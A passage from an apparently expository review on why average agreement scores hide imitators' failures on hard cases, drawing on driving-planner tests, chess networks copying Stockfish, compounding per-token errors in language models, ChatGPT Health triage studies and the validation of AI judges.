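Easy and hard recordings may differ in many ways besides difficulty, which weakens comparisons between them. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) instead vary the difficulty of the same scene. They take an ordinary traffic scene and change another road user's movements just enough to create a threat, such as the car in front braking or a car in the next lane cutting in. They keep only scenes in which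 the driver could still avoid a crash after the threat became visible.

Two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, drove through 100 edited scenes from each of two public collections, along with the original versions. A planner failed a scene if it left the road or was at fault in a collision.

| Scenes | Planner | Failures in original scenes | Failures in edited scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
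| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% |

Almost all the extra failures were collisions with the vehicle whose movements the researchers had changed. In their main set of braking and cut-in scenes, the driver could avoid every crash by braking in the lane at no more than 2 metres per second squared. The study's threshold for hard braking is 3, so many of these scenes would be easy for an attentive person. They are rare in recorded driving, which may be why the planners fail.

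Zeng and colleagues then made the threats more severe. In the harder cut-ins, the other car moved into the lane and braked to a stop. Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 9% in the milder versions to 58% in these scenes, and Diffusion Planner's rose from 2% to 15%. The gap between the two planners was 43 percentage points in the harder cut-ins, compared with about two in ordinary nuScenes traffic. The planners ranked in the same order in ordinary traffic, but those results gave little idea of how much worse Flow Planner would be in an emergency.

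The original CommonRoad scenes were partly easy by design, because the researchers built them from Diffusion Planner's own plans and discarded those that ended in a crash. A reactive planner they ran for reference also failed more often in the edited scenes (8%) than in the originals (1%), so imitation may not be the only cause of the increase. Because the researchers created the threats themselves, the study doesn't show how often such threats occur on real roads.

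Training on the edited scenes helped. Zeng and colleagues trained Diffusion Planner further on its original data, with or without additional scenes. They tested it on new dangerous scenes and on their ordinary versions.

| Scenes added to the training data | Failures in dangerous scenes | Failures in ordinary versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary scenes | 40.5% | 4.9% |
| Dangerous scenes | 34.0% | 3.3% |
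| Dangerous scenes, with a 1.5-second following gap | 26.7% | 1.8% |

The failure rates are high because the researchers chose test scenes in which the planner had already failed or nearly failed. Adding ordinary scenes made the planner slightly better in ordinary traffic and worse in dangerous traffic, so its average over mostly ordinary driving would have improved. Adding dangerous scenes reduced both kinds of failure. The largest reduction in the table came from also changing the driving the planner imitated, so that its car stayed 1.5 seconds behind the one in front. That planner covered less ground in ordinary traffic, by almost 4% of the recorded driver's distance.

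### Copying a chess program without its search

In chess, the expert can be a program, which researchers can ask about as many positions as they like. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, giving it 50 milliseconds to search each of about 15 billion moves. They then trained networks to predict these evaluations without searching. To choose a move, a network evaluates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest.

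They tested the networks on 10,000 puzzles from Lichess, an online chess site, and in a tournament. A player has to find every move of a puzzle's solution to get credit. The tournament results are *Elo ratings*, in which a player rated d points below an opponent should score

1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

of the available points on average, with a draw worth half a point.

| Player | Searches ahead? | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
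|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | No | 88.9% | 2025 |
| Network with 136 million parameters | No | 94.5% | 2259 |
| Network with 270 million parameters | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, network that proposes moves | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (the expert) | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 100.0% | 2935 |

The largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, 4.4 percentage points fewer than Stockfish, the expert it copied. In the tournament it was 412 Elo points weaker, so it should score about 8.5% of the available points against Stockfish. Larger networks came closer to Stockfish, which is consistent with small imitators lacking capacity, but doubling the size from 136 million to 270 million parameters added just 40 Elo points.

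Puzzle scores become less informative near 100%. The two versions of Stockfish differ by only 0.2 percentage points on puzzles but by 224 Elo points. Puzzle scores can also rank players in the wrong order of strength. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a rival program, can propose moves without search. This network failed more than twice as many puzzles as the largest imitator but was about equally strong in the tournament. Leela's developers trained the network differently, and it receives the game's earlier positions, so the comparison shows only that puzzle accuracy and playing strength are different things.

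In a smaller experiment, a 9-million-parameter network chose Stockfish's preferred move in only 63% of positions. This figure probably understates how well the network plays, because choosing a move almost as good as Stockfish's does little damage. When moves tied exactly, Ruoss and colleagues counted only one of them, chosen arbitrarily, as correct.

Two chess networks can agree with an expert almost equally often and differ greatly in strength. A network that learned by behaviour cloning matched Stockfish's move in 56.7% of positions. Another that learned to judge positions matched it in 58.5%, after training on almost the same number of positions. The second network solved 77.5% of puzzles, compared with 65.7% for the first, and was 257 Elo points stronger when the researchers played the methods against each other. At that difference in rating, it should score about 81% against the first.

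Strong chess players who reviewed the largest network's games found that most of its losses to other programs each came from a single tactical blunder. This fits the idea that much of what is at stake depends on a few decisions. The network's Lichess rating was 2895 against humans and 2299 against programs. The gap may arise because programs punish blunders more reliably, though the two groups' ratings are also hard to compare.

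An imitator can also have trouble in positions that are trivial for the expert. When almost every move was winning, the network gave them all the same evaluation and could switch between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that the program would play Stockfish's choice whenever the network rated each of its top five moves at least 99% likely to win and Stockfish confirmed it.

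The smallest network also played worse from unfamiliar positions. Its rating was 2054 in ordinary chess against programs but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. As with the edited traffic scenes, this may have been partly because the network had seen nothing similar in training.

### Longer mates and harder puzzles

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, August 2026) began with a stronger imitator, a newer network from Leela Chess Zero. The network learned to predict how often Leela's search examined each move, and it can play from a single calculation without searching. It solved 93.9% of 100,000 randomly chosen Lichess puzzles, but only 60.0% of 20,000 puzzles rated at least 2400 for difficulty.

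Lichess calculates these ratings from how often people solve each puzzle, so puzzles that are hard for people were also hard for this network. Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between human and model difficulty in most of the question sets they gave to language models, so the extent to which an imitator finds the same cases hard as people do seems to depend on the task.

The chess failures were also more concentrated in hard cases than the driving failures. Puzzles rated 2400 or higher made up at least 5% of the random sample, judging by the sizes of the groups the researchers divided it into. At a 40% failure rate, they would account for about a third of all failures or more. The hardest 10% of driving segments accounted for about 17% of MGAIL's failures.

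The number of moves needed to force checkmate is another measure of difficulty, and it doesn't depend on how well humans or the network perform. A longer mate generally requires a deeper search, but it also gives the network more chances to go wrong, so part of any fall in accuracy comes simply from the number of moves. To solve a mate in five, the network has to find the first move and then solve a mate in four. Dividing the success rate for each length by the rate for the next shorter one therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the network finds the first move.

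| Length of forced mate | Solved completely | Estimated success on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

The estimate assumes that the position after a correct first move is as hard as a typical puzzle of that length. If so, the network missed the first move of a mate in five about a quarter of the time, but almost never missed a mate in one. This is some of the clearest evidence for the third premise, because the measure of difficulty is close to the amount of search an expert program needs.

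Many of the failures were near misses. The network had to move in about 232,000 puzzle positions and chose wrongly in 6,840 of them. In 71% of these, the correct move was its second choice. Further training corrected some near misses, but never a position in which the network had originally given the correct move a probability below 5%.

### Better at hard puzzles, worse at chess

Averages hide failures on hard cases, but looking only at a hard test set can also go wrong, as Miłosz and colleagues show. They trained several new versions of the network, each for 2,000 steps. Some learned by playing against themselves, with different rules to keep them from settling on one line of play too soon. Another learned only from solutions to puzzles that were not in the test sets.

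| Version | All puzzles | Puzzles rated 2400 or more | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.9% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Self-play, with a penalty for abandoning moves the original considered promising | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Self-play, with a reward for varied moves | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

The version trained on puzzles improved most on both puzzle sets, by 7.9 percentage points on the hard one. It also became much worse at chess, with 169 wins, 101 draws and 730 losses in 1,000 games against the original network. The two self-play versions scored almost the same as each other on the puzzles, and their Elo ratings were too close to the original's to show much difference in strength.

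Miłosz and colleagues attribute the collapse to training the network on a fixed set of puzzles instead of the positions that came up in its own games. Puzzles may also encourage bad habits, because they usually have one winning move and the solver knows it exists. Most positions in a game offer no such move, and a player who keeps looking for a brilliant sacrifice will often lose material for nothing.

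The network's results on all puzzles would not have revealed the problem either, because even the easier puzzles are a selected sample of chess positions. The problem appeared only in whole games. The driving studies found a milder version of the same effect, in which planners trained only on the hardest scenes did worse in easy ones. A hard test set can show where an imitator is weak, but anyone choosing a chess player by its score on hard puzzles would have picked the version that lost 73% of its games to the original.

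## How can a model match nearly every step and still reach a different answer?

A chess game, a drive or a long calculation is a single task made up of many steps, and one bad step can ruin it. If developers count each step as a separate case when they measure agreement, an imitator can have an excellent agreement rate and still often fail at the whole task.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that an imitator matches its expert on 99.9% of steps and that the steps are independent of one another. The chance that it matches on all of T steps is 0.999^T, which for 1,000 steps is about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same kind of formula for the length of the task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error spoils the task, then it has a probability s of completing a task of about

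ln(s) / ln(p)

steps.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising the agreement rate from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it lets the imitator complete tasks ten times as long.

Real steps are rarely independent, so disagreements may cluster in a few tasks. At 99.9% agreement, 1,000 tasks with 1,000 steps each have 1,000 disagreements in total. If these are independent, about 368 tasks have none, but if they all fall in the same 100 tasks, 900 have none. Some disagreements also do no harm, and an imitator can sometimes repair a mistake later, but one mistake can also make the next more likely.

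Sinha and colleagues found this last effect in a simple task. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, the models were less accurate than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not. The best of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

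### Neutral and divergent differences

Language models write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token is a step where two models can agree or differ. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The larger model is the expert here, though both learned from R1.

The large model first answered 2,094 questions, using 7.6 million tokens. Fu and colleagues then had the small model predict each token of these answers from the text before it. When the prediction differed from the large model's token, they substituted it and let the large model finish the sentence. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the new sentence with the original. It labelled the difference *neutral* if the sentences meant the same thing, as with "let's" and "let us", and *divergent* if the meaning,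 logic or conclusion had changed. In one example, the large model wrote that 9999² is hard and began to rewrite it, while the small model's token led to a sentence that just stated a value.

| Type of question | Tokens that differed | Tokens that were divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Programming | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Other questions | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

The large and small models chose the same token 89% of the time, but on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the large model got 57% right and the small one 12%. Fu and colleagues report that the models' final answers differed on 45% of the problems. That figure equals the gap between the two accuracies and is probably a minimum, since the models may also have given different wrong answers to the same problem.

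Most divergent tokens cannot have led to a wrong answer. The large model's mathematics solutions contained an average of 139 points where the small model would have diverged, and if every divergence had caused an error, the small model would almost never have solved a problem. The third model judged only whether a sentence had changed direction, and a solution can often reach the same answer by another route.

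To test whether these tokens explained the small model's poor results, Fu and colleagues corrected them. They trained a router, a small network that uses the small model's output to predict whether that model's next token will diverge. When the router predicts a divergence, the large model writes that token and the small model then continues. The large model wrote about 13% of the tokens. Average accuracy on a programming test, a set of graduate-level science questions and AIME rose from 10% to 46%. The large model alone averaged 50%, so the corrections closed about 90% of the gap. On AIME, the combination scored 55% and ran 2.8 times as fast as the large model.

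Which tokens the large model wrote mattered more than how many. When the researchers trained the router to detect all differences, including neutral ones, accuracy on AIME was only 40%, even though the large model wrote slightly more of the text.

### The few tokens that decide an answer

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, found a similar pattern with a 0.6-billion-parameter model without special training in reasoning and an 8-billion-parameter model with it. They compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to every possible next token, this time along the small model's own text. The disagreement was heavy-tailed, with a Gini coefficient of 0.936. The coefficient is 0 if disagreement is spread evenly across tokens and close to 1 if a few tokens account for nearly all of it. The largest disagreements mostly came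 in the first fifth of an answer.

The researchers then let the larger model write some of the tokens:

| Tokens written by the larger model | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0% |
| 25%, chosen at random | 26.4% |
| 25%, all at the beginning | 25.7% |
| About 4%, where the models disagreed most | 29.1% |
| About 13%, where the models disagreed most | 52.4% |
| All | 78.1% |

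Replacing 4% of the small model's tokens with the larger model's, at the points where the two models disagreed most, helped more than replacing 25% at random. But replacing 13% closed only about three-fifths of the gap between the models, less than Fu and colleagues' router did. About a third of the replaced tokens were planning words, though such words made up only 2% of the small model's text. In one example, the larger model added a brief check at an ambiguous sentence, and the small model then did the arithmetic correctly by itself.

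These experiments show that much of a long answer's outcome depends on a few steps, but they are weaker evidence that those steps are hard. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so no token is hard in the sense of taking the expert longer. Shen and colleagues found that large disagreements tend to occur where the small model is uncertain. But Fu and colleagues point out that two models can agree on a challenging step and then diverge on a token that looks easy.

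Training can also reduce most disagreements while making the worst ones more common. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models*, studied a method in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher would have given to each token. At points where the two had disagreed strongly before training, they measured how far the student's probability for the recorded token fell below the teacher's. Training cut the share of these points with a gap of at least 0.2 by 30%, but the share with a gap of at least 0.8 rose from 3.8% to 4.5%.

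The cause may be the usual loss function, which scales the correction for each token by the probability the student already assigns it. A token with almost no probability under the student therefore gets almost no correction, however high its probability under the teacher. Peng and colleagues added a second loss without this weakness at the fifth of points with the most disagreement. The share of very large gaps fell to 2.8%, and the student's average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 33.4%, compared with 31.6% for the usual method.

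### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Fu and colleagues measured agreement on text that the large model had written. When the small model works alone, it has to continue its own text, and a divergent token can lead to text the large model would never have written. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem for behaviour cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* and showed that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task.

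To see why, let ε be the imitator's error rate in situations that the expert encounters, and suppose that after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at the beginning costs all T steps, one at the next step costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

If the imitator's error rate on the expert's path, ε, is 0.1% and the task has 100 steps, the imitator makes about 5 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if it could stay on that path. With 1,000 steps, it makes about 368 instead of 1. It would then be right on only 63% of steps along its own path, despite agreeing with the expert on 99.9% of steps along the expert's path.

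Mistakes are easier to recover from in most tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the imitator's total extra loss is at most uTε, where ε is its error rate on its own path. A driver who drifts slightly to one side can usually steer back, so u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T.

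A method called DAgger is designed to reduce the imitator's errors in situations that its own actions lead to. The imitator acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the imitator reached, and the developers add these answers to the training data and train again. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Christiano's proposal to have people label random cases from a system's own operation also provides training data on situations the system itself encounters, as does the training method that Peng and colleagues studied. All three need an expert who is available to answer new questions.

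### When longer tasks need not mean more errors

Under some conditions, behaviour cloning can avoid this growth in errors without any new answers from the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from a 2024 result by Dylan Foster, one of their co-authors, and others. Suppose that developers have n complete demonstrations and N possible models, one of which behaves exactly like the expert. They choose the model that gives the highest probability to the expert's recorded actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the imitator and the expert is then at most

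2 × ln(N/δ) / n.

The Hellinger distance used here compares the probabilities that the expert and the imitator give to whole sequences of actions. The bound does not depend on the task length T, so longer tasks need no more demonstrations if N stays the same. This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result because they hold the error rate per step fixed. Here, that rate can fall as tasks get longer, since longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from.

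A small imitator often fails one of these conditions because it may be unable to behave exactly like a large model. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors can then grow with length again. Even if one of the available models is close to the expert, the usual training method can choose another whose squared distance from the expert is about T times as large. They show that every training method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness on some problems. Another statistical method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical.

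A robot imitating an expert almost never matches the expert's action exactly, because an action such as a steering angle can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a simple imitator's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grows by 10% per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away if nobody intervenes. The demonstrations may not show which of two possible systems the imitator is controlling, and actions that steady one can destabilise the other.

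"Simple" here means that the imitator responds smoothly to small changes in the situation and that any randomness in its actions does not depend on the situation. More complex imitators can avoid the problem, for example by committing to several actions at a time. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. In a simulation of one difficult system, committing to eight actions at once greatly reduced the errors, but doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the trained imitators. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method can rule out exponential growth in errors using recorded demonstrations alone.

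### The closest match and the best driver

In driving, actions are continuous and each one affects what the driver faces next. Researchers can compare a planner's output with recorded human driving (open-loop testing) or let the planner control a simulated car (closed-loop testing). Li, Liu and colleagues reported in *Sequence of Expert* (December 2025) that the planners closest to the recordings were often not the ones that performed best when controlling the simulated car.

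Much of Li and colleagues' evidence comes from a planner called Pluto, which they tested after each full pass through its training data. The version from pass 24 matched the recordings best, but the version from pass 23 drove best when the other traffic repeated its recorded movements, and the version from pass 18 drove best when the traffic could react. The match with the recordings improved steadily during training, while the driving scores went up and down. They also trained Pluto four times from different random starting points. On any one type of scene, the best versions from these runs differed by at most about 2 percentage points in the open-loop test, but sometimes by more than 10 in the simulator.

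These comparisons mostly involve versions of one planner, and passes 23 and 24 are consecutive. They show that agreement with recordings is a poor way to choose between similar planners, but not that it cannot be used to separate good planners from bad ones. PDM-Open, a planner tailored to open-loop tests, is a starker example. Its only inputs are the centre line of the route and the car's own recent movements, so it cannot detect other vehicles. In the simulator with replayed traffic, it scored 54 out of 100, compared with 76 for a simple rule-based driver and 89 for Pluto.

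If small errors build up because each leads to the next, a second planner should be able to interrupt them. Li and colleagues tested this by having two versions of the Pluto planner take turns at every planning step. The two versions collided in 42 and 43 of 1,118 test scenes when driving alone, and in 36 when taking turns. In 39 scenes, only one version had collided alone, and taking turns reduced these collisions to 9. Taking turns prevented none of the collisions in the 23 scenes where both had collided alone, and it caused collisions in four scenes where neither had.

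## Do AI substitutes for doctors and graders agree less on the hard cases?

People now use AI systems in place of doctors and graders, and researchers compare the systems with the experts they replace. Most of these systems are general-purpose language models, trained on large amounts of text and then trained further. Unlike the driving planners and chess networks, they did not learn by copying one expert's recorded decisions, so they are imitators only in the broad sense. But an average can hide their failures on hard cases in the same way.

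### ChatGPT Health's advice to 60 invented patients

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its *triage*, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 vignettes, or short descriptions of invented patients, based on 30 scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as blood tests.

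They submitted each vignette in 16 versions, for 960 responses in total. The versions covered every combination of four factors, each with two options: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms, and whether an obstacle such as poor insurance made it hard to see a doctor.

Three physicians independently used published guidelines to set the correct urgency. They chose a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other half. The table shows results for the vignettes with a single correct level.

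| Correct advice | Vignettes | Advice was correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health gave the wrong advice in 65% of responses to nonurgent cases and *under-triaged* 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The study's abstract says that the most dangerous failures were in nonurgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%), but those percentages are success rates, not failure rates.

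Its advice was acceptable in 81% of all 960 responses. In ordinary use, the average would be even less informative about emergencies. If emergencies made up 1% of questions, getting half of them wrong would lower the average by only half a percentage point.

The 52% comes from two scenarios. According to the study's supplementary tables, 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses concerned a patient whose asthma attack had persisted after four uses of an inhaler. The other five concerned a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In all 33, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its explanations for the asthma patient mentioned a raised level of carbon dioxide, an early sign that breathing is failing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

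Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergency scenarios, it under-triaged the patient in 17% of responses, so the under-triage rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

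### Objections and retests

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test allowed only one message and told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information.

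The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) contains other objections. One reviewer pointed out that the study had not really tested the chatbot 960 times, because most of the changes between conditions hardly affected its advice. Another thought that people in an emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some people will ask a chatbot anyway, and that even rare failures can cause harm when many people use a product.

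*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the basic versions of the 60 vignettes. With the original prompt, the models gave acceptable advice 82% of the time, close to ChatGPT Health's 80% on the same versions. They under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses, and all of these errors were about the asthma patient without measurements. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the same four vignettes, so the 17% is fairly compared with one in four, not with 52%.

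The researchers also varied how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer:

| Patient's message | Model's answer | Acceptable advice | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter with explanation and confidence | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84% | 21% |

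The average varied by less than 6 percentage points across the four formats, while under-triage of emergencies varied by 33. Much of this variation may come from scoring. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also assigned all the free-text answers to the four levels, and every under-triaged emergency was scored as "within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to see someone the same day and to go to the emergency department if a test result was high, but the scale has no level for such advice. However, the models wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring.

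Having to answer with a letter can also make models look less safe. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models on their own asthma scenario. Three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but in at most 6 of 25 when they had to pick a letter.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) cites a retest in which another medical AI system, OpenEvidence, did better than ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies. The rate was 25% when the patient described only symptoms and zero when the message included measurements.

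### Severe cases and difficult cases

How urgent a case is depends more on the stakes than on its difficulty. A textbook heart attack, for example, is urgent but not hard to diagnose. These results therefore don't show that ChatGPT Health does worse as cases get more difficult, though errors on emergencies still make an average overstate its reliability.

To test that, researchers would have to vary difficulty while keeping urgency the same. The two sets of emergencies come close to doing this. ChatGPT Health made no errors on the textbook emergencies and erred half the time on the asthma and diabetes cases, where the danger lay in how the patient's condition might develop. The asthma and diabetes cases seem harder, but nobody measured how long doctors needed for them, and the researchers chose the textbook cases after seeing the first results. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced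 clinician would delay care for the patients ChatGPT Health under-triaged, which suggests that experts would find these cases easy. But a clinician who worked with Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

Removing the measurements also makes a case harder without changing the patient's condition. On the vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health was right 78% of the time with measurements and 55% without them. The accuracy of the six models in the retest fell from 87% to 77%. This supports the third premise, but the physicians' correct answer stayed the same when the measurements were removed. Without measurements, ChatGPT Health recommended overly urgent care in 95% of responses to nonurgent cases, and some of that caution may be sensible when a patient's test results are unknown.

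The study's closest equivalent to hard cases may be the vignettes for which physicians accepted two levels. ChatGPT Health's advice was acceptable in 96% of responses to these, compared with 66% for the clear ones. But a random guess among the four levels would be right half the time on the two-level vignettes and only a quarter of the time on the clear ones. The advice on the two-level vignettes was also somewhat unstable. A misleading opinion from a friend or relative raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3% to 13%.

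In psychiatric cases, by contrast, chatbots were most accurate on emergencies, where the stakes were highest. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 vignettes that GPT-5.4 had written and a psychiatrist had checked. The chatbots chose the intended urgency level for 94% of emergencies, 52% of cases that needed care within 24–48 hours, 20% of those that needed it within a week, and 46% of routine ones. In 97% of their errors, the advice was too urgent. Their average accuracy understated how well they recognised emergencies, but they still missed the emergency in 23 of 415 responses, and reported high confidence every time.

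A system's general caution explains part of both patterns. A chatbot that told everybody to go to hospital would recognise every emergency, and one that usually gave moderate answers would do best on moderate cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked cases by urgency about equally well and differed mainly in their cutoffs between urgency levels. When the researchers adjusted the cutoffs for each chatbot, average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot recognised fewer emergencies.

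Chatbots with the same average accuracy can miss very different numbers of emergencies. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B both averaged 49.1% accuracy over the four levels, but DeepSeek-V3.2 missed none of the 28 emergencies, while Qwen3-235B missed eight.

### How developers validate AI judges

Developers also use language models to grade other models' work. They usually validate such an *AI judge* by having people and the judge rate the same sample, then reporting an average measure of agreement or correlation. If the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, developers tend to accept it as a substitute. OpenAI used this reasoning when it compared its grader's 66% with the human graders' 71%.

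Some AI judges do match people on every task that researchers check. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* used three, which assessed a proposed law's structure, whether it was scientifically valid, and whether a model had memorised it. Each judge's agreement with the experts fell within the range of the experts' agreement with one another. The validity and memorisation judges had kappas of 0.82 and 0.77 with the majority view of five experts, on 135 items each. Weilnhammer and colleagues used a judge for the simpler job of sorting chatbots' written advice by urgency. It agreed with two human coders 82% of the time, compared with 83% between the coders themselves.

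These results show that AI judges can be comparable to people across tasks, but the results don't separate easy items from hard ones. Comparing a judge with a majority of experts can also make the judge look better than it is. Suppose that each expert is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and that their errors are independent. Two experts then agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). The majority of five experts is right 97% of the time, so a judge that is right on only 76% of questions also agrees with the majority about 75% of the time. The judge would look as good as an expert despite making 60% more errors. Comparing the judge with one expert at a time avoids this problem.

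Similar average scores are also weak evidence of agreement. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three law students and three AI judges rate GPT-5.4's analyses of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Both groups ranked three prompting methods in the same order for thoroughness of reasoning, and their average scores differed by less than 0.4 on a five-point scale. But the AI judges' ratings, though consistent with one another, aligned only weakly with the students'.

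### Different items are hard for people and for AI judges

A language model judge could agree with people on average and still struggle with different items than they do. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for this in ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Eight people and 17 language models had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence.

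The researchers used a form of item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, to predict each rating from the summary's overall quality, the strictness of the rater and the quality being scored. They then calculated what they call residual hardness:

residual hardness = average over raters of |actual rating − predicted rating|.

A high value means the ratings of one quality of one summary are far from what the model predicts, often because the raters disagree. The researchers calculated it separately for people and AI judges.

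The two groups' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of residual hardness, or how hard each summary was to rate, had a rank correlation of only 0.09. When the researchers kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for hardness stayed at 0.09.

AI judges and people tended to find different kinds of rating task hard. Cong and colleagues called a task hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median. Judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its article was hard for the AI judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging coherence was hard for the AI judges in 35% of cases and for people in 57%. An evaluator who checks an AI judge only on the items that people find hard will therefore miss many of the items on which the judge is unstable.

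This weakens the third premise for AI judges, much as Kordi and colleagues' results did for models that answer questions. But residual hardness measures how scattered the ratings are, not how much time or skill an item takes. It is also noisy when each item has only a few raters, which pushes correlations towards zero. The largest judges had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

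### Exam answers on which the rules are silent

Raters may also disagree because an item has no settled answer. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essay answers to questions written for a mock Thai bar exam. All the graders had the official grading rules and a model answer.

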